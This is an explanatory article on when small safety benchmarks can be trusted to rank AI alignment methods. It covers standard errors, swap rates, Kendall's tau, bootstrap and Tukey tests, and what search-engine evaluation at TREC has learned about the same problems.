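# When small safety evaluations can be trusted to rank alignment methods correctly

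## What does it mean for an evaluation to rank alignment methods correctly?

An alignment method is a procedure for training or prompting an AI model so that it behaves more safely. One method might train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on thousands of examples of polite refusals. Another might leave the model unchanged and put a page of rules at the start of every conversation. Researchers compare methods by applying each one to the same starting model, testing each result on a safety benchmark (a standard set of test cases and grading rules), and ranking the methods by score.

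An evaluation's ranking of methods is a measurement, so it can change when the evaluation is repeated. Benchmark papers rarely address this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Researchers who evaluate search engines faced the same problem decades ago, and much, but not all, of what they learned applies to safety benchmarks.

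### From a method to a score

Researchers can test a training method only through the models it produces. Training is partly random. For instance, the order in which a model sees its examples depends on a random number called the training seed. Two runs of the same method with different seeds produce different models, and one may be safer than the other. If method B involves training, its name therefore refers to all the models it could produce, and an evaluation with one training run per method tests only one of them. Methods that only change the prompt don't have this problem.

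The model then responds to the items, which are the individual test cases. An item may be a one-line request for help with a crime or a long scenario in which the model works as an office assistant. A benchmark might contain 200 items, and its builders could just as well have chosen 200 others. The responses vary too, because language models normally pick each word at random from a list of likely candidates. The same model can refuse a request on one try and comply on the next.

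The last component is the scorer, which turns a response into a grade. It can be a human rater, a fixed rule such as checking whether the response contains "I can't help", or an AI judge, a second language model that grades by a written rubric. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) treats a safety benchmark as a set of prompts plus a scorer and shows how much the scorer matters. It uses five benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Thirteen open models answered each benchmark's prompts once, and all five scorers graded every answer. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the share of responses graded unsafe was about 12% under JailbreakBench's scorer, which checks for specific harmful details, about 45% under StrongREJECT's, and 97% under ForbiddenQuestions' own, which flags almost anything that resembles an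 answer.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which includes the sampling of responses and the training seed, from data noise, which comes from the choice of items. Rerunning an evaluation reveals the sampling part of prediction noise but not data noise, because every run uses the same items. Wang points out that some evaluations report only the spread between such runs. For alignment methods, it helps to split prediction noise further into sampling noise and seed noise. Averaging ten responses per item reduces sampling noise but not seed noise, because all ten responses come from one trained model.

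### The correct order

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposes treating a benchmark's items as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of similar items. The benchmark score then estimates the average over that population. The same idea extends to scorers and training seeds. The correct order of two alignment methods is the order of the average scores they would get with unlimited items of the same kind, unlimited scorers applying the same standard, and unlimited training runs. An evaluation ranks the methods correctly when its result matches this order, which nobody ever observes. It is reliable to the extent that repeating it with new items, scorers and training runs would give the same result.

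Some purposes don't need the unlimited version. A company choosing which of two finished models to release doesn't need to know what other seeds would have produced. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where the goal is to know those particular questions and data noise is irrelevant. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So there can be solid evidence that B beat A on a benchmark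 while it remains uncertain whether B is better at that kind of task in general. Anyone recommending an alignment method for general use is making the broader claim.

It is important that scorers apply the same standard. Adding raters fixes disagreement caused by one rater being tired, but not disagreement about what to measure. If one rater flags anything ethically worrying and another requires specific harmful details, averaging their scores produces a ranking that reflects neither standard.

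That is already a problem of validity, which is how far a score measures the property it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues note that alignment benchmarks often target properties with contested definitions, such as harmlessness. A benchmark can also give consistent scores without measuring the intended property. For example, a method might teach a model to refuse any request containing words like "bomb" or "poison". The model would do well on a benchmark of blunt harmful requests, even with new items, raters and seeds, but it would still help anyone who phrased the same requests more carefully. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, describes the general case, in which a benchmark reproduces the same score while leaving out part of what it should cover. Reliability is still worth establishing early, because a ranking that changes with the sample of items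 is not evidence about which method is safer.

### A worked comparison

Take two methods, A and B. A fails on 12% of items and B on 8%. Since both face the same items, the results also show where the failures overlap:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 84% | 4% |
| **A fails** | 8% | 4% |

The figures 12% and 8% are mean scores across items, where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. On a 200-item benchmark, A fails 24 items and B fails 16, so B looks better by four percentage points.

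To judge that gap, we can use the paired difference, which is A's score minus B's score on the same item. It is +1 on the 8% of items where only A fails, −1 on the 4% where only B fails, and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.04, the same four points. Only 24 of the 200 items affect the order, with A alone failing 16 and B alone failing 8.

The standard error estimates how far an average would typically fall from its long-run value if someone drew a new set of items. It equals the standard deviation of the per-item values, which measures how widely they scatter around their mean, divided by the square root of the number of items. Here the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 0.08 + 0.04 − 0.04² = 0.1184, so the standard deviation is 0.344 and the standard error is 0.344 / √200, or about 2.4 points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many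 items.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. Intervals built this way contain the long-run value in about 95% of repeats. For A and B, the interval runs from −0.8 to 8.8 points, which includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) explains that a significance test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good. For A and B, that probability is about 10%. This does not mean the methods are equal, only that 200 items are too few to rule out chance at the 5% level. Four points is still the best estimate of the gap, and B is still more likely to be the better method.

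Pairing, which means testing both methods on the same items, reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores. Wang compares it to exams. If two students take exams from different years, a gap between their marks may only mean that one year's questions were easier, so the same gap on the same questions is stronger evidence. The standard error for A and B would be 3.0 points instead of 2.4 if they had faced separate sets of 200 items. The reduction comes from items that are hard for both methods, and Miller calls it "free" because it needs no extra data. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing and by 8 points with it. Averaging many answers per problem as well lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

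The standard error of 2.4 points covers only the draw of items and the sampling of one response to each. It leaves out variation from the scorer and the training seed, which no formula can estimate because the data contain only one of each. Such omissions can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for A and B, the real standard error would be at least 4 points, as large as the gap between them.

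### Why an order can be easier to get right than a score

Ranking methods correctly takes less data than measuring their failure rates precisely, provided the rates are far apart. With 200 items, the 95% interval for A's failure rate runs from 7.5% to 16.5%, which is too wide for most purposes. If a method C fails on 40% of items, its interval is even wider, from 33% to 47%. Yet the 28-point gap between A and C is nearly seven standard errors even without pairing, so there is practically no chance that fresh items would reverse the order. A and B are only four points apart, so ranking them takes more data than measuring each one fairly precisely. Even someone who knew each failure rate to within two points, which would be precise for a small benchmark, could not be sure which method was better. If the gap were one point instead of four, the same degree of certainty would take about sixteen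 times as many items.

When Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked 13 models under different combinations of prompts and scorers, the top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle. Gemma-2-IT, a model with ordinary safety training, was always among the three safest. Two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. The order in between changed, and one model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places. Unfortunately, researchers most need a benchmark for comparisons in the middle, where they are choosing between two methods that both work fairly well. They don't need one to learn that removing a model's safety training makes it less safe.

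Another advantage of rankings is that some errors cancel out. A harsh scorer that adds five points to every method's failure rate makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking. Search engine evaluation has long relied on this.

### What search-engine evaluation has to offer

Information retrieval is the field of computer science that invented search engines. Clough and Sanderson write in *Evaluating the performance of information retrieval systems using test collections* that such evaluations focus on how systems perform relative to each other rather than on their absolute scores. The standard tool is the test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of topics (statements of what a searcher wants to find), and a set of relevance judgments (records of which documents answer which topic). Cyril Cleverdon built the collection that later ones were modeled on at Cranfield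 in England in the 1960s, using 1,400 scientific papers and a little over 220 questions from researchers in the field.

NIST has run the Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, every year since 1992 on the same plan. In the early years it issued 50 new topics a year. For Topic 200, for example, systems had to find documents on how foreign textile imports had affected the US textile industry, with a paragraph explaining what would count. Research groups run their systems on the topics and submit a "run", a ranked list of documents for each topic. Nobody could read the whole collection, so human assessors judge only a pool of documents gathered from the top results of a set of contributing systems. Each run gets a score on every topic, and its average score determines its rank. The 2025 conference drew 73 groups from 23 countries.

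Disagreement between assessors worried people from the start. Sanderson describes a comparison, published in 1956, of two library catalogues in which each team made its own relevance judgments and one team was much more liberal than the other. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, note that relevance judgments differ between judges, and even for one judge at different times, but that the comparative effectiveness of retrieval methods stays stable when the judgments change.

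The parts of a test collection correspond fairly well to those of a safety benchmark:

| Search evaluation | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Topic | Item (a prompt or scenario) |
| Search system | Model that an alignment method produced |
| Run | The model's responses to all items |
| Assessor's relevance judgments | Scorer's grades, made afresh for each new response |
| Average score over topics | Failure rate over items |
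| Document set | No close counterpart, except the simulated files and tools in some agent tests |

Retrieval researchers settled on Kendall's tau to measure how well two rankings agree. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Five methods make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives a tau of (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. *Fewer Topics?* (Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues) uses tau to check whether a subset of topics ranks systems as the full set does, and warns that tau alone does not show whether the pairs that changed places were practically tied or clearly different.

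Tau can also be high when one system has moved many places in the ranking. Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, compared two rankings of the same runs on a collection of COVID-19 research, before and after assessors added more relevance judgments. When the runs were ranked by one measure of search quality, tau was 0.945, yet at least one run had dropped 33 places.

One difference between search systems and alignment methods limits the comparison. A search system is usually finished software that returns the same list whenever it is given the same topic, while an alignment method produces a new model with each training seed. *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* (Harman and Buckley, 2009) splits a retrieval score into effects of the topic, the system, the system's settings and the interactions among them. That breakdown has no term for random variation in building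 the system, so anyone who uses it for alignment methods has to add one.

The other difference is that safety scores often cluster at one end of the scale. Retrieval scores vary widely. Harman and Buckley show that at one TREC even the best result on each topic ranged from almost perfect to barely 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two systems therefore get different scores on most topics, so most topics help show which is better. A and B, by contrast, get the same grade on 88% of items. Khan and Hadfield-Menell had to drop the ForbiddenQuestions scorer from their rankings because it labeled nearly every response unsafe, which left almost nothing to tell the models apart. Numbers from retrieval therefore need converting before anyone applies them to safety. Clough and Sanderson advise using at least 50 topics, but a safety benchmark of 50 items would contain, on average, only six on which A and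 B differ.

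## How often would a fresh set of items reverse the order?

The direct way to learn whether a ranking would hold on new items is to write a second set and run the comparison again. Benchmark builders rarely have the budget for that, but they can split a large set in half and use one half as the repeat. Retrieval researchers started doing this in the late 1990s, once TREC had archived per-topic scores for dozens of systems a year. Two systems swap when their order differs between the two sets, and the swap rate is the share of comparisons in which this happens.

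### The swap method

Justin Zobel published an early version of this test in 1998. He split the topics of one TREC (Text REtrieval Conference) in half, treated one half as a small test collection and the other as a stand-in for real use, and checked whether the system that won on the first half also won on the second.

Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, used data from nine retrieval methods, each run on 21 human-written versions of the queries for the same 50 topics. For each pair of methods, they counted how often each one won, treating any gap below a chosen threshold as a tie. They took the more frequent order as correct, counted each result in the opposite order as an error, and divided the number of errors by the number of comparisons, including ties, to get the error rate. If method X beat Y on 17 of the 21 versions, lost on 3 and tied on 1, that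 pair's error rate would be 3/21, or 14%.

Precision at 30, the share of relevant documents among the first 30 results, had about twice the error rate of average precision, which also counts relevant documents further down the list. Buckley and Voorhees also found support for the rule of thumb that an experiment needs at least 25 queries and that 50 is better. But every version of the queries covered the same 50 topics, so these error rates show the effect of rewording a search request, not of changing the topic.

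Two years later the same researchers tested the effect of new topics. The procedure of Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, has five steps:

1. Pick a set size, such as 25 topics, and draw two sets of that size at random with no topic in common.
2. Average each system's scores over each set.
3. For every pair of systems, note the gap on the first set and check whether the second set gives the opposite order.
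4. Put the comparison in a group with others whose gaps were about the same size.
5. Repeat with new random draws, then divide the number of swaps in each group by the number of comparisons.

This gives an error rate for each combination of set size and observed gap. A researcher who finds a five-point gap on 25 topics can look up how often a second set of 25 reversed a gap of that size.

The TREC collections had 50 topics each, so two separate sets could have at most 25 topics each. For larger sets, Voorhees and Buckley extrapolated from the trend at smaller sizes. The error rates were higher than they had expected. They estimated that around 50 topics are needed for a five-point gap on a 100-point scale to reliably show which system is better.

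### Calculating a swap rate

Counting swaps takes many systems and many topics. For a single pair of methods, a short calculation gives a good approximation.

In the running example, the paired difference between methods A and B has a long-run average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.344. Over a set of *n* items, the average difference will vary from set to set in roughly a bell curve (a normal distribution) centered on 0.04, with a standard error of 0.344/√*n*. The set gives the right order when its average difference is above zero. The probability of that is

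*p* = Φ(0.04 × √*n* / 0.344),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its center. With 100 items, the number in the brackets is 0.04 × 10 / 0.344 = 1.16, and Φ(1.16) is 0.88. So 100 items give the right order about 88% of the time.

Now take two separate sets of 100. They disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or if the first is wrong and the second right, which has the same probability. The swap rate is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), or about 21% here. Other set sizes work the same way:

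| Items per set | One set gives the right order | Two sets disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% | 33% |
| 100 | 88% | 21% |
| 200 | 95% | 10% |
| 400 | 99% | 2% |

Fifty items would satisfy the retrieval rule of thumb, but two such sets would disagree about A and B a third of the time.

The worst possible swap rate is 50%, because two sets that each ranked the methods by coin toss would still agree half the time. A swap rate of 21% is therefore worse than it may sound. Inverting the formula gives the chance that one set is right, *p* = (1 + √(1 − 2*s*))/2, where *s* is the swap rate. This helps when comparing papers that define the error differently. Buckley and Voorhees counted the less frequent order as the error, which is roughly 1 − *p*, while Voorhees and Buckley counted disagreements between two sets. An evaluation with a 12% error rate by the first definition would have a rate of about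 21% by the second.

The calculation ignores ties, which are common when each item is scored pass or fail. On 100 items, A and B tie about 6% of the time. The 21% figure assumes that a coin toss settles each tie. If only strict reversals count, the swap rate falls to about 16%, so anyone who publishes a swap rate should explain how they counted ties. With 400 items, ties happen less than 1% of the time, and how they are counted hardly matters. The bell curve is also a poor approximation when only a handful of items separate two methods, so an exact binomial calculation is better then.

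### What a single result implies

The figures in the table hold if the true gap between A and B is four points. A researcher with one benchmark result knows only the observed gap, which may be larger or smaller than the true gap by chance.

Suppose A and B are compared on 200 items and B comes out four points ahead, with a standard error of 2.4 points on the gap. A fresh set of 200 items should reverse the order about 12% of the time. The first result and the repeat each have their own error, so the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 2.4, or 3.4 points, and the repeat should land around four points, give or take 3.4. If the true gap were exactly four points, only the repeat's error would matter, and the order would reverse about 5% of the time.

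*Topic set size design* (Sakai, 2015) mentions a statistic of this kind, which the psychologist Peter Killeen proposed as an alternative to the p-value. It is the probability that a replication would give a result in the same direction, and for A and B it is 88%. The calculation assumes that every size of gap was equally plausible before the test. In practice, most new methods differ little from the ones they are meant to improve on, so an observed gap is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, and the real chance of a reversal is higher than 12%.

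### Significant results that failed to repeat

Zobel's 1998 study had found 25 topics more than sufficient, a more optimistic result than Voorhees and Buckley's. The data and methods were similar, but Zobel used significance tests, while Voorhees and Buckley looked only at the size of the gap. A five-point average gap may come from small gains on most topics or from very large gains on two or three. A fresh set of topics is much more likely to reverse the gap in the second case, and a significance test can distinguish the two cases because it accounts for how much the differences vary across topics.

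In 2005 Mark Sanderson and Zobel checked how well three significance tests predicted which system would win on other topics. The t-test uses the size of the difference on each topic, the Wilcoxon test uses the rank order of those sizes, and the sign test counts only how many topics each system won. The t-test and the Wilcoxon test predicted about equally well, and both did better than the sign test. With pass/fail scores, every nonzero difference has the same size, so the sign test loses no information by ignoring size. Sanderson and Zobel also warned that with 25 topics or fewer, even a significant difference did not justify confidence in the order. They found pairs of systems that differed significantly on one sample of topics but not on another.

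In *Topic set size redux*, Voorhees (2009) tested 50-topic sets without extrapolating, by randomly splitting 100 topics in half and counting conflicts between significant results. Occasionally one system was significantly better than another on one half and significantly worse on the other. Voorhees concluded that 50 topics were clearly too few for an unstable measure such as precision at 10. Even for stable measures, she advised researchers to "remain skeptical of conclusions demonstrated on only a single test collection" (quoted in Sakai).

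The calculation for a single result shows why we should expect such failures. Suppose a difference just reaches significance at the 5% level, so it is 1.96 standard errors from zero. By the same reasoning as before, a fresh set of equal size will reverse the order about 8% of the time. It will give a significant result in the same direction only half the time, because the repeat is as likely to fall below the first result as above it. It should give a significant result in the opposite direction about 0.3% of the time. A TREC with 129 submitted runs has 8,256 pairs, so a few such contradictions are to be expected.

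If one group finds that B is significantly better than A and another group fails to find a significant difference, their results don't necessarily contradict each other. If the first result was borderline, the second group had about an even chance of finding no significant difference.

### Why a high rank correlation says little about close pairs

If two item sets put a share *s* of all pairs of methods in opposite orders, and there are no ties, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 1 − 2*s*. A swap rate of 5% therefore corresponds to a tau of 0.9, which Voorhees once suggested as the point where two rankings are effectively equivalent.

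Both figures are averages over every pair, including pairs whose order is obvious without a benchmark. Suppose A and B are tested alongside three much worse methods, which fail on 40%, 60% and 80% of items. With 100 items per set, A and B swap 21% of the time, and the other nine pairs practically never swap. The average swap rate is 2.1%, and the average tau is 0.96. Leaving out the three worse methods raises the average swap rate to 21%, even though the benchmark is the same.

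In a more extreme case, twelve methods form six groups of two. The groups differ widely in quality, but the two methods in each group are equally good, so only six of the 66 pairs of methods are close. If chance alone decides the order within each group, two item sets will disagree on three of those six pairs on average. Tau will then average (63 − 3)/66, or 0.91, which is above Voorhees's threshold even though the evaluation cannot distinguish the methods in any of the close pairs.

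Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, warned that decisions based on fixed tau thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed, partly because a wide range of scores among the systems makes a high tau more likely. Leaving out obviously bad systems can reduce the problem. Some studies, including Voorhees and Buckley (2002), drop the worst-scoring 25% of systems to exclude defective ones, as Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) note in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability*. Webber and colleagues kept the weak systems because they only wanted to compare measures with one another, but they cautioned that keeping them inflates the share of pairs that an evaluation appears to separate.

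Another study shows that disagreements concentrate among close pairs. In *Using Replicates in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Voorhees split the documents of three collections in half, instead of the topics. For each of 11 different splits, she tested every pair of runs for a significant difference. Only 2% to 13% of pairs got different verdicts from different splits, depending on the collection and the measure, but Voorhees remarked that these were probably the pairs people cared about.

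The comparison that usually matters is between a new alignment method and the best existing one, so the swap rate for that pair needs to be calculated separately. Voorhees and Buckley grouped pairs by the size of the gap between their scores, which prevents low swap rates among pairs with large gaps from masking higher rates among pairs with small ones.

### Stability scores for AI benchmarks

Several stability scores summarize a whole ranking. Webber and colleagues describe one from their earlier work called predictivity, which is the Kendall's tau between the rankings of systems on two random sets of topics. When the two sets are halves of one collection, this is a split-half score.

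Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, apply a similar idea to language models. They tested 11 models on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, and built reduced versions with about 35% of the items. To compute their Stability Score, they draw 100 random samples of the reduced size from the same data (bootstrap samples), rank the models on each, and average tau across all pairs of rankings. The score averaged 0.69 overall, ranging from 0.58 for knowledge benchmarks to 0.76 for mathematics. Ignoring ties, 0.69 means that two samples put about 15.5% of model pairs in opposite orders. The models' average scores ranged widely, from about 29% to 69%, so closely matched pairs must have swapped order a good deal more often.

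Qian and colleagues also compared rankings on their reduced benchmarks with rankings on the full ones, and got an average tau of 0.93. They had picked the items in the reduced benchmarks for quality, and the full benchmarks contain those same items, so 0.93 measures how well a chosen subset reproduces a known ranking. The 0.69 is more relevant to a repeat with fresh items, because it comes from comparing random samples of items with one another.

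A stability score also differs from agreement with the correct order. In the running example, the average tau between two sets of 100 items is 1 − 2 × 0.215, or 0.57 for this one pair. The average tau between one set and the correct order is higher, at 0.88 − 0.12, or 0.76. When all pairs are equally hard, the average tau with the correct order is the square root of the stability score, because 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) equals (2*p* − 1)². When some pairs are harder than others, it lies between the stability score and its square root. A stability score of 0.69 therefore implies an average tau between 0.69 and 0.83 with the order on the full benchmark. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation*, developed estimators for the quantity that is harder to estimate, the expected tau between the ranking on a test collection and the ranking by true average scores, which nobody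 can observe.

### Running the method on a safety benchmark

Anyone who has stored every method's score on every item can run the swap method on a safety benchmark without calling a model again. The data form a table with one row per item, one column per method, and a 1 wherever a method failed. For a 200-item benchmark, each repeat shuffles the rows, splits them into halves of 100, computes each method's failure rate on both halves, and records for every pair of methods the gap on the first half and whether the second half reversed the order. A thousand repeats take seconds. Grouping the results by gap, such as 0 to 2 points and 2 to 4 points, then gives a swap rate for each gap size. Rewordings of the same scenario should all go into the same half, because otherwise the two halves share much of their content and agree more often than they should.

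The result is for sets of 100 items, but the full set has 200. For a group of pairs with similar gaps, we can convert the swap rate to *p* and then to a number of standard errors. Multiplying that number by √2 adjusts for the doubled number of items. A swap rate of 21% corresponds to *p* = 0.88 and 1.16 standard errors, which becomes 1.64 for the full set and corresponds to the 200-item row of the table above. This is safer than extending a curve by eye, but it still assumes that the new items would be of the same kind.

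Repeated splits can mislead when there is only one pair of methods. On the 200-item benchmark, B leads A by eight items, so B's leads in the two halves must add up to eight. If B trails by one item in one half, it leads by nine in the other. As a result, random splits reverse A and B only about 10% of the time, counting a tie as half a swap, compared with the 21% expected for two independent sets of 100 items. If B was lucky in the choice of items, that luck carries over to every split. For a single pair, the share of splits that reverse the order is approximately the p-value of a paired significance test on the full set, which was also about 10%, so more splits would add nothing to that test. The swap method is more useful when there are many pairs, because luck exaggerates some gaps and shrinks others, and the average swap rate reflects both.

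Like the standard error, the swap rate leaves out variation from scorers and training runs. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* notes that noise in retrieval results comes mainly from topics, though also from documents and assessors, so swapping topics captures most of the noise for search engines. The same may not hold for alignment methods. If one AI judge graded every response and favors B's style of refusal, B gains in both halves and the swap rate doesn't rise. Webber and colleagues give the extreme example of a measure that ranks systems by name, which would produce the same order for any set of topics.

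Training seeds cause the same problem. Suppose B's failure rate is four points lower than A's on average, but each method's rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of three points. The gap between one run of A and one run of B then has a standard deviation of √2 × 3, or about 4.2 points, so the A model will be safer than the B model about 17% of the time. With thousands of items, the two halves would agree on that wrong order almost every time, and the swap rate would be close to zero. But two research groups that each trained one model with each method would reach opposite conclusions about 29% of the time.

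## How many pairs of methods can the evaluation tell apart?

A swap rate shows how often gaps of a given size reverse. Someone who has scored ten methods on one benchmark also wants to know which of the 45 pairs differ by more than chance would explain. Sakai (2006), in *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap*, proposed measuring discriminative power, the share of all pairs whose difference is statistically significant. If 27 of the 45 pairs differ significantly, discriminative power is 60%.

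Sakai compared measures of search quality by counting how many pairs of runs each one separates. If one measure separates more pairs than another on the same topics and runs, researchers who use it need fewer topics to get a significant result. Researchers can use the same count to compare two scorers on one safety benchmark, or two benchmarks on one set of methods.

### The bootstrap procedure

Sakai, in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, a lecture on retrieval evaluation, sets out the test that he originally used:

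1. For a pair of systems, take the paired difference on every topic. Divide the average difference by its standard error to get a test statistic, *t*.
2. Subtract the average from every difference. The shifted differences now average zero, as they would if the two systems were equally good (the null hypothesis), but they vary as much as before.
3. Draw as many shifted differences as there are topics, at random and with replacement, so that some topics come up twice and others not at all. Compute *t* for this draw.
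4. Repeat the draw, say 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of draws in which *t*, ignoring its sign, is at least as large as the real one.
5. Do the same for every pair, and count the pairs whose p-value is below the chosen level.

The results also give an estimate of how large a gap two systems need for significance. Sakai points out that the swap method cannot estimate this directly for the full topic set, because it only compares halves. For methods A and B on 200 items, with a standard error of 2.43 points, the required gap is 1.96 × 2.43, or about 4.8 points. Sakai later used a simpler estimate, the smallest gap in the results that was significant. This estimate is too low for most pairs, because it tends to come from a pair whose differences happened to vary very little.

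### What the comparison of retrieval measures found

Sakai (2007), in *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, applied the procedure to the best run from each of 15 teams, which makes 105 pairs. There was one set of 50 Chinese topics and another of 47 Japanese topics. Besides average precision, he tested Q-measure and nDCG, two measures that give more credit for highly relevant documents than for partly relevant ones. At the 1% significance level, with standard settings, they separated these shares of the pairs:

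| Measure | Chinese topics | Japanese topics |
|---|---|---|
| Q-measure | 65% | 54% |
| Average precision | 61% | 55% |
| nDCG | 56% | 58% |

On the Chinese topics, two systems scored with Q-measure had to differ by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the evaluation to tell them apart, which Sakai called quite large. The order of the three measures reversed on the Japanese topics, so differences of a few percentage points in discriminative power mean little, though larger ones can matter. One setting of nDCG controls how patient the imagined searcher is, and an extreme value lowered nDCG's discriminative power on the Chinese topics from 56% to 47%, with the same runs, topics and relevance judgments.

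*Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests* (Sakai, 2007) compared seven measures on four data sets and found results generally consistent with those of the swap method and similar procedures. Earlier studies contain at least one exception, judging by the summary in Webber and colleagues. Precision at 1,000 was among the most stable measures in Buckley and Voorhees's 2000 study, but the least discriminative in Sakai's 2006 comparison. This may be because Buckley and Voorhees counted near-ties as comparisons without error, so a measure that gives most systems similar scores can have a low error rate without separating many of them.

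### False positives across many pairs

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good methods. If all ten methods were equally good, testing the 45 pairs separately would produce 45 × 0.05, or about two, false positives on average.

The chance of at least one false positive in *k* independent tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^*k*. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) gives the example of six systems, which make 15 pairs, so the chance is 53%. Ten methods make 45 pairs, for which the formula gives 90%. But pairs that share a method are not independent, because a method that is lucky with the items looks better than all nine others at once. Allowing for this, and assuming every pair is equally noisy, the chance for ten equally good methods is about 63%. The average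 number of false positives is still 2.25, so when any occur, there are usually several.

Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, tested the same pairs of runs with and without a correction for multiple tests. On one TREC collection with 5,995 pairs and sets of 125 topics, uncorrected t-tests found about 4,721 significant differences, and a corrected test found about 3,134. They concluded from drops like this that 40 to 50% of uncorrected significant results are probably false positives. This seems far too high. Even if the two runs in every pair were equally good, tests at the 5% level should produce only about 300 false positives, which is 6% of 4,721. Most of the differences that the correction removed must therefore have been real.

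False positives can make up a larger share of the significant results when the systems are similar. Ferro and Sanderson also did a separate analysis of pairs of runs from the same team, which are often variants of one system. These pairs are the closest parallel to alignment methods applied to one starting model. With 25 topics, about 143 of 435 such pairs were significantly different without correction. By the same calculation, up to 22 of those 143, or 15%, could be false positives.

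Significant differences between one team's runs were also less likely to repeat on other topics. For example, two runs from RMIT University scored 0.719 and 0.653, a significant difference across all 50 topics. When Ferro and Sanderson split the topics into random halves, 76% of splits gave a significant difference in only one half. No split gave a significant difference in the opposite direction, so the problem was too few topics rather than a wrong order.

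### The randomised Tukey HSD test

The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 45 pairs, each p-value would have to be below 0.11% instead of 5%. Sakai, in *BOOTS*, the web page for his bootstrap software, recommends testing all pairs at once with a randomised version of Tukey's "honestly significant difference" (HSD) test. It works as follows:

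1. Put the scores in a table with one row per item and one column per method.
2. Shuffle the scores within each row at random. If all methods were equally good, any score in the row could just as well have come from any of them.
3. Average each column, and record the gap between the highest and lowest averages.
4. Repeat this many times. Otero and colleagues used 100,000 shuffles.
5. For each real pair, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the recorded gap was at least as large as the pair's observed gap.

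The test compares each pair's gap with the largest gap that chance produces among ten methods, rather than with the typical gap between two. This keeps the chance of any false positive at about 5% if all ten are equally good. It also increases the gap needed for significance, which on 200 items would rise from 4.8 points to about 7.7 if every pair were as noisy as A and B. Including a very bad method increases it further, because the test shuffles that method's failures into every column. Before running the test, it is best to leave out any method that nobody is considering.

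Otero and colleagues tested several corrections on simulated search systems designed to be equally good, using sets of 3, 5 and 10 systems and between 10 and 50 topics. Without correction, there were far too many false positives. Among the corrected tests, only the randomised Tukey HSD test had the intended error rate, and the others were mostly too strict.

Yet for practical use they recommended the Wilcoxon test with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which found the most real differences in TREC data. The correction sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × (its position)/*k*. That result and all those before it count as significant. With 45 pairs, the smallest p-value is compared with 0.11% and the twentieth with 2.2%. The aim is that, on average, no more than 5% of the differences reported as significant are false.

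A researcher looking for promising methods to study further can accept a few false positives, so the Benjamini-Hochberg correction makes sense. Tukey's test is better for someone about to publish a claim about one particular pair. If the comparison of A and B was the only one planned from the start, no correction is needed. Comparing one new method with nine existing ones takes nine tests, rather than the 45 needed to compare all ten with each other.

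### Choosing a test for pass/fail and graded scores

McNemar's exact test is the natural choice for comparing two methods with pass/fail scores. It uses only the items on which the methods differ and treats each one as a coin toss. A and B differ on 24 of 200 items, with a 16–8 split. The p-value is about 15%, the chance that 24 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly.

The bell-curve approximation gave 10%. The exact test is conservative because item counts are whole numbers, so the p-value moves in steps. With 24 differing items, a 17–7 split gives a p-value of 6.4% and an 18–6 split gives 2.3%, so the false-positive rate at the 5% level is only 2.3%.

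The test can't give a significant result if A and B differ on only five items, since even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 6.25%. With six, the split has to be 6–0. A and B differ on about six items in a 50-item benchmark, so B would have to win all of them for its lead to be significant.

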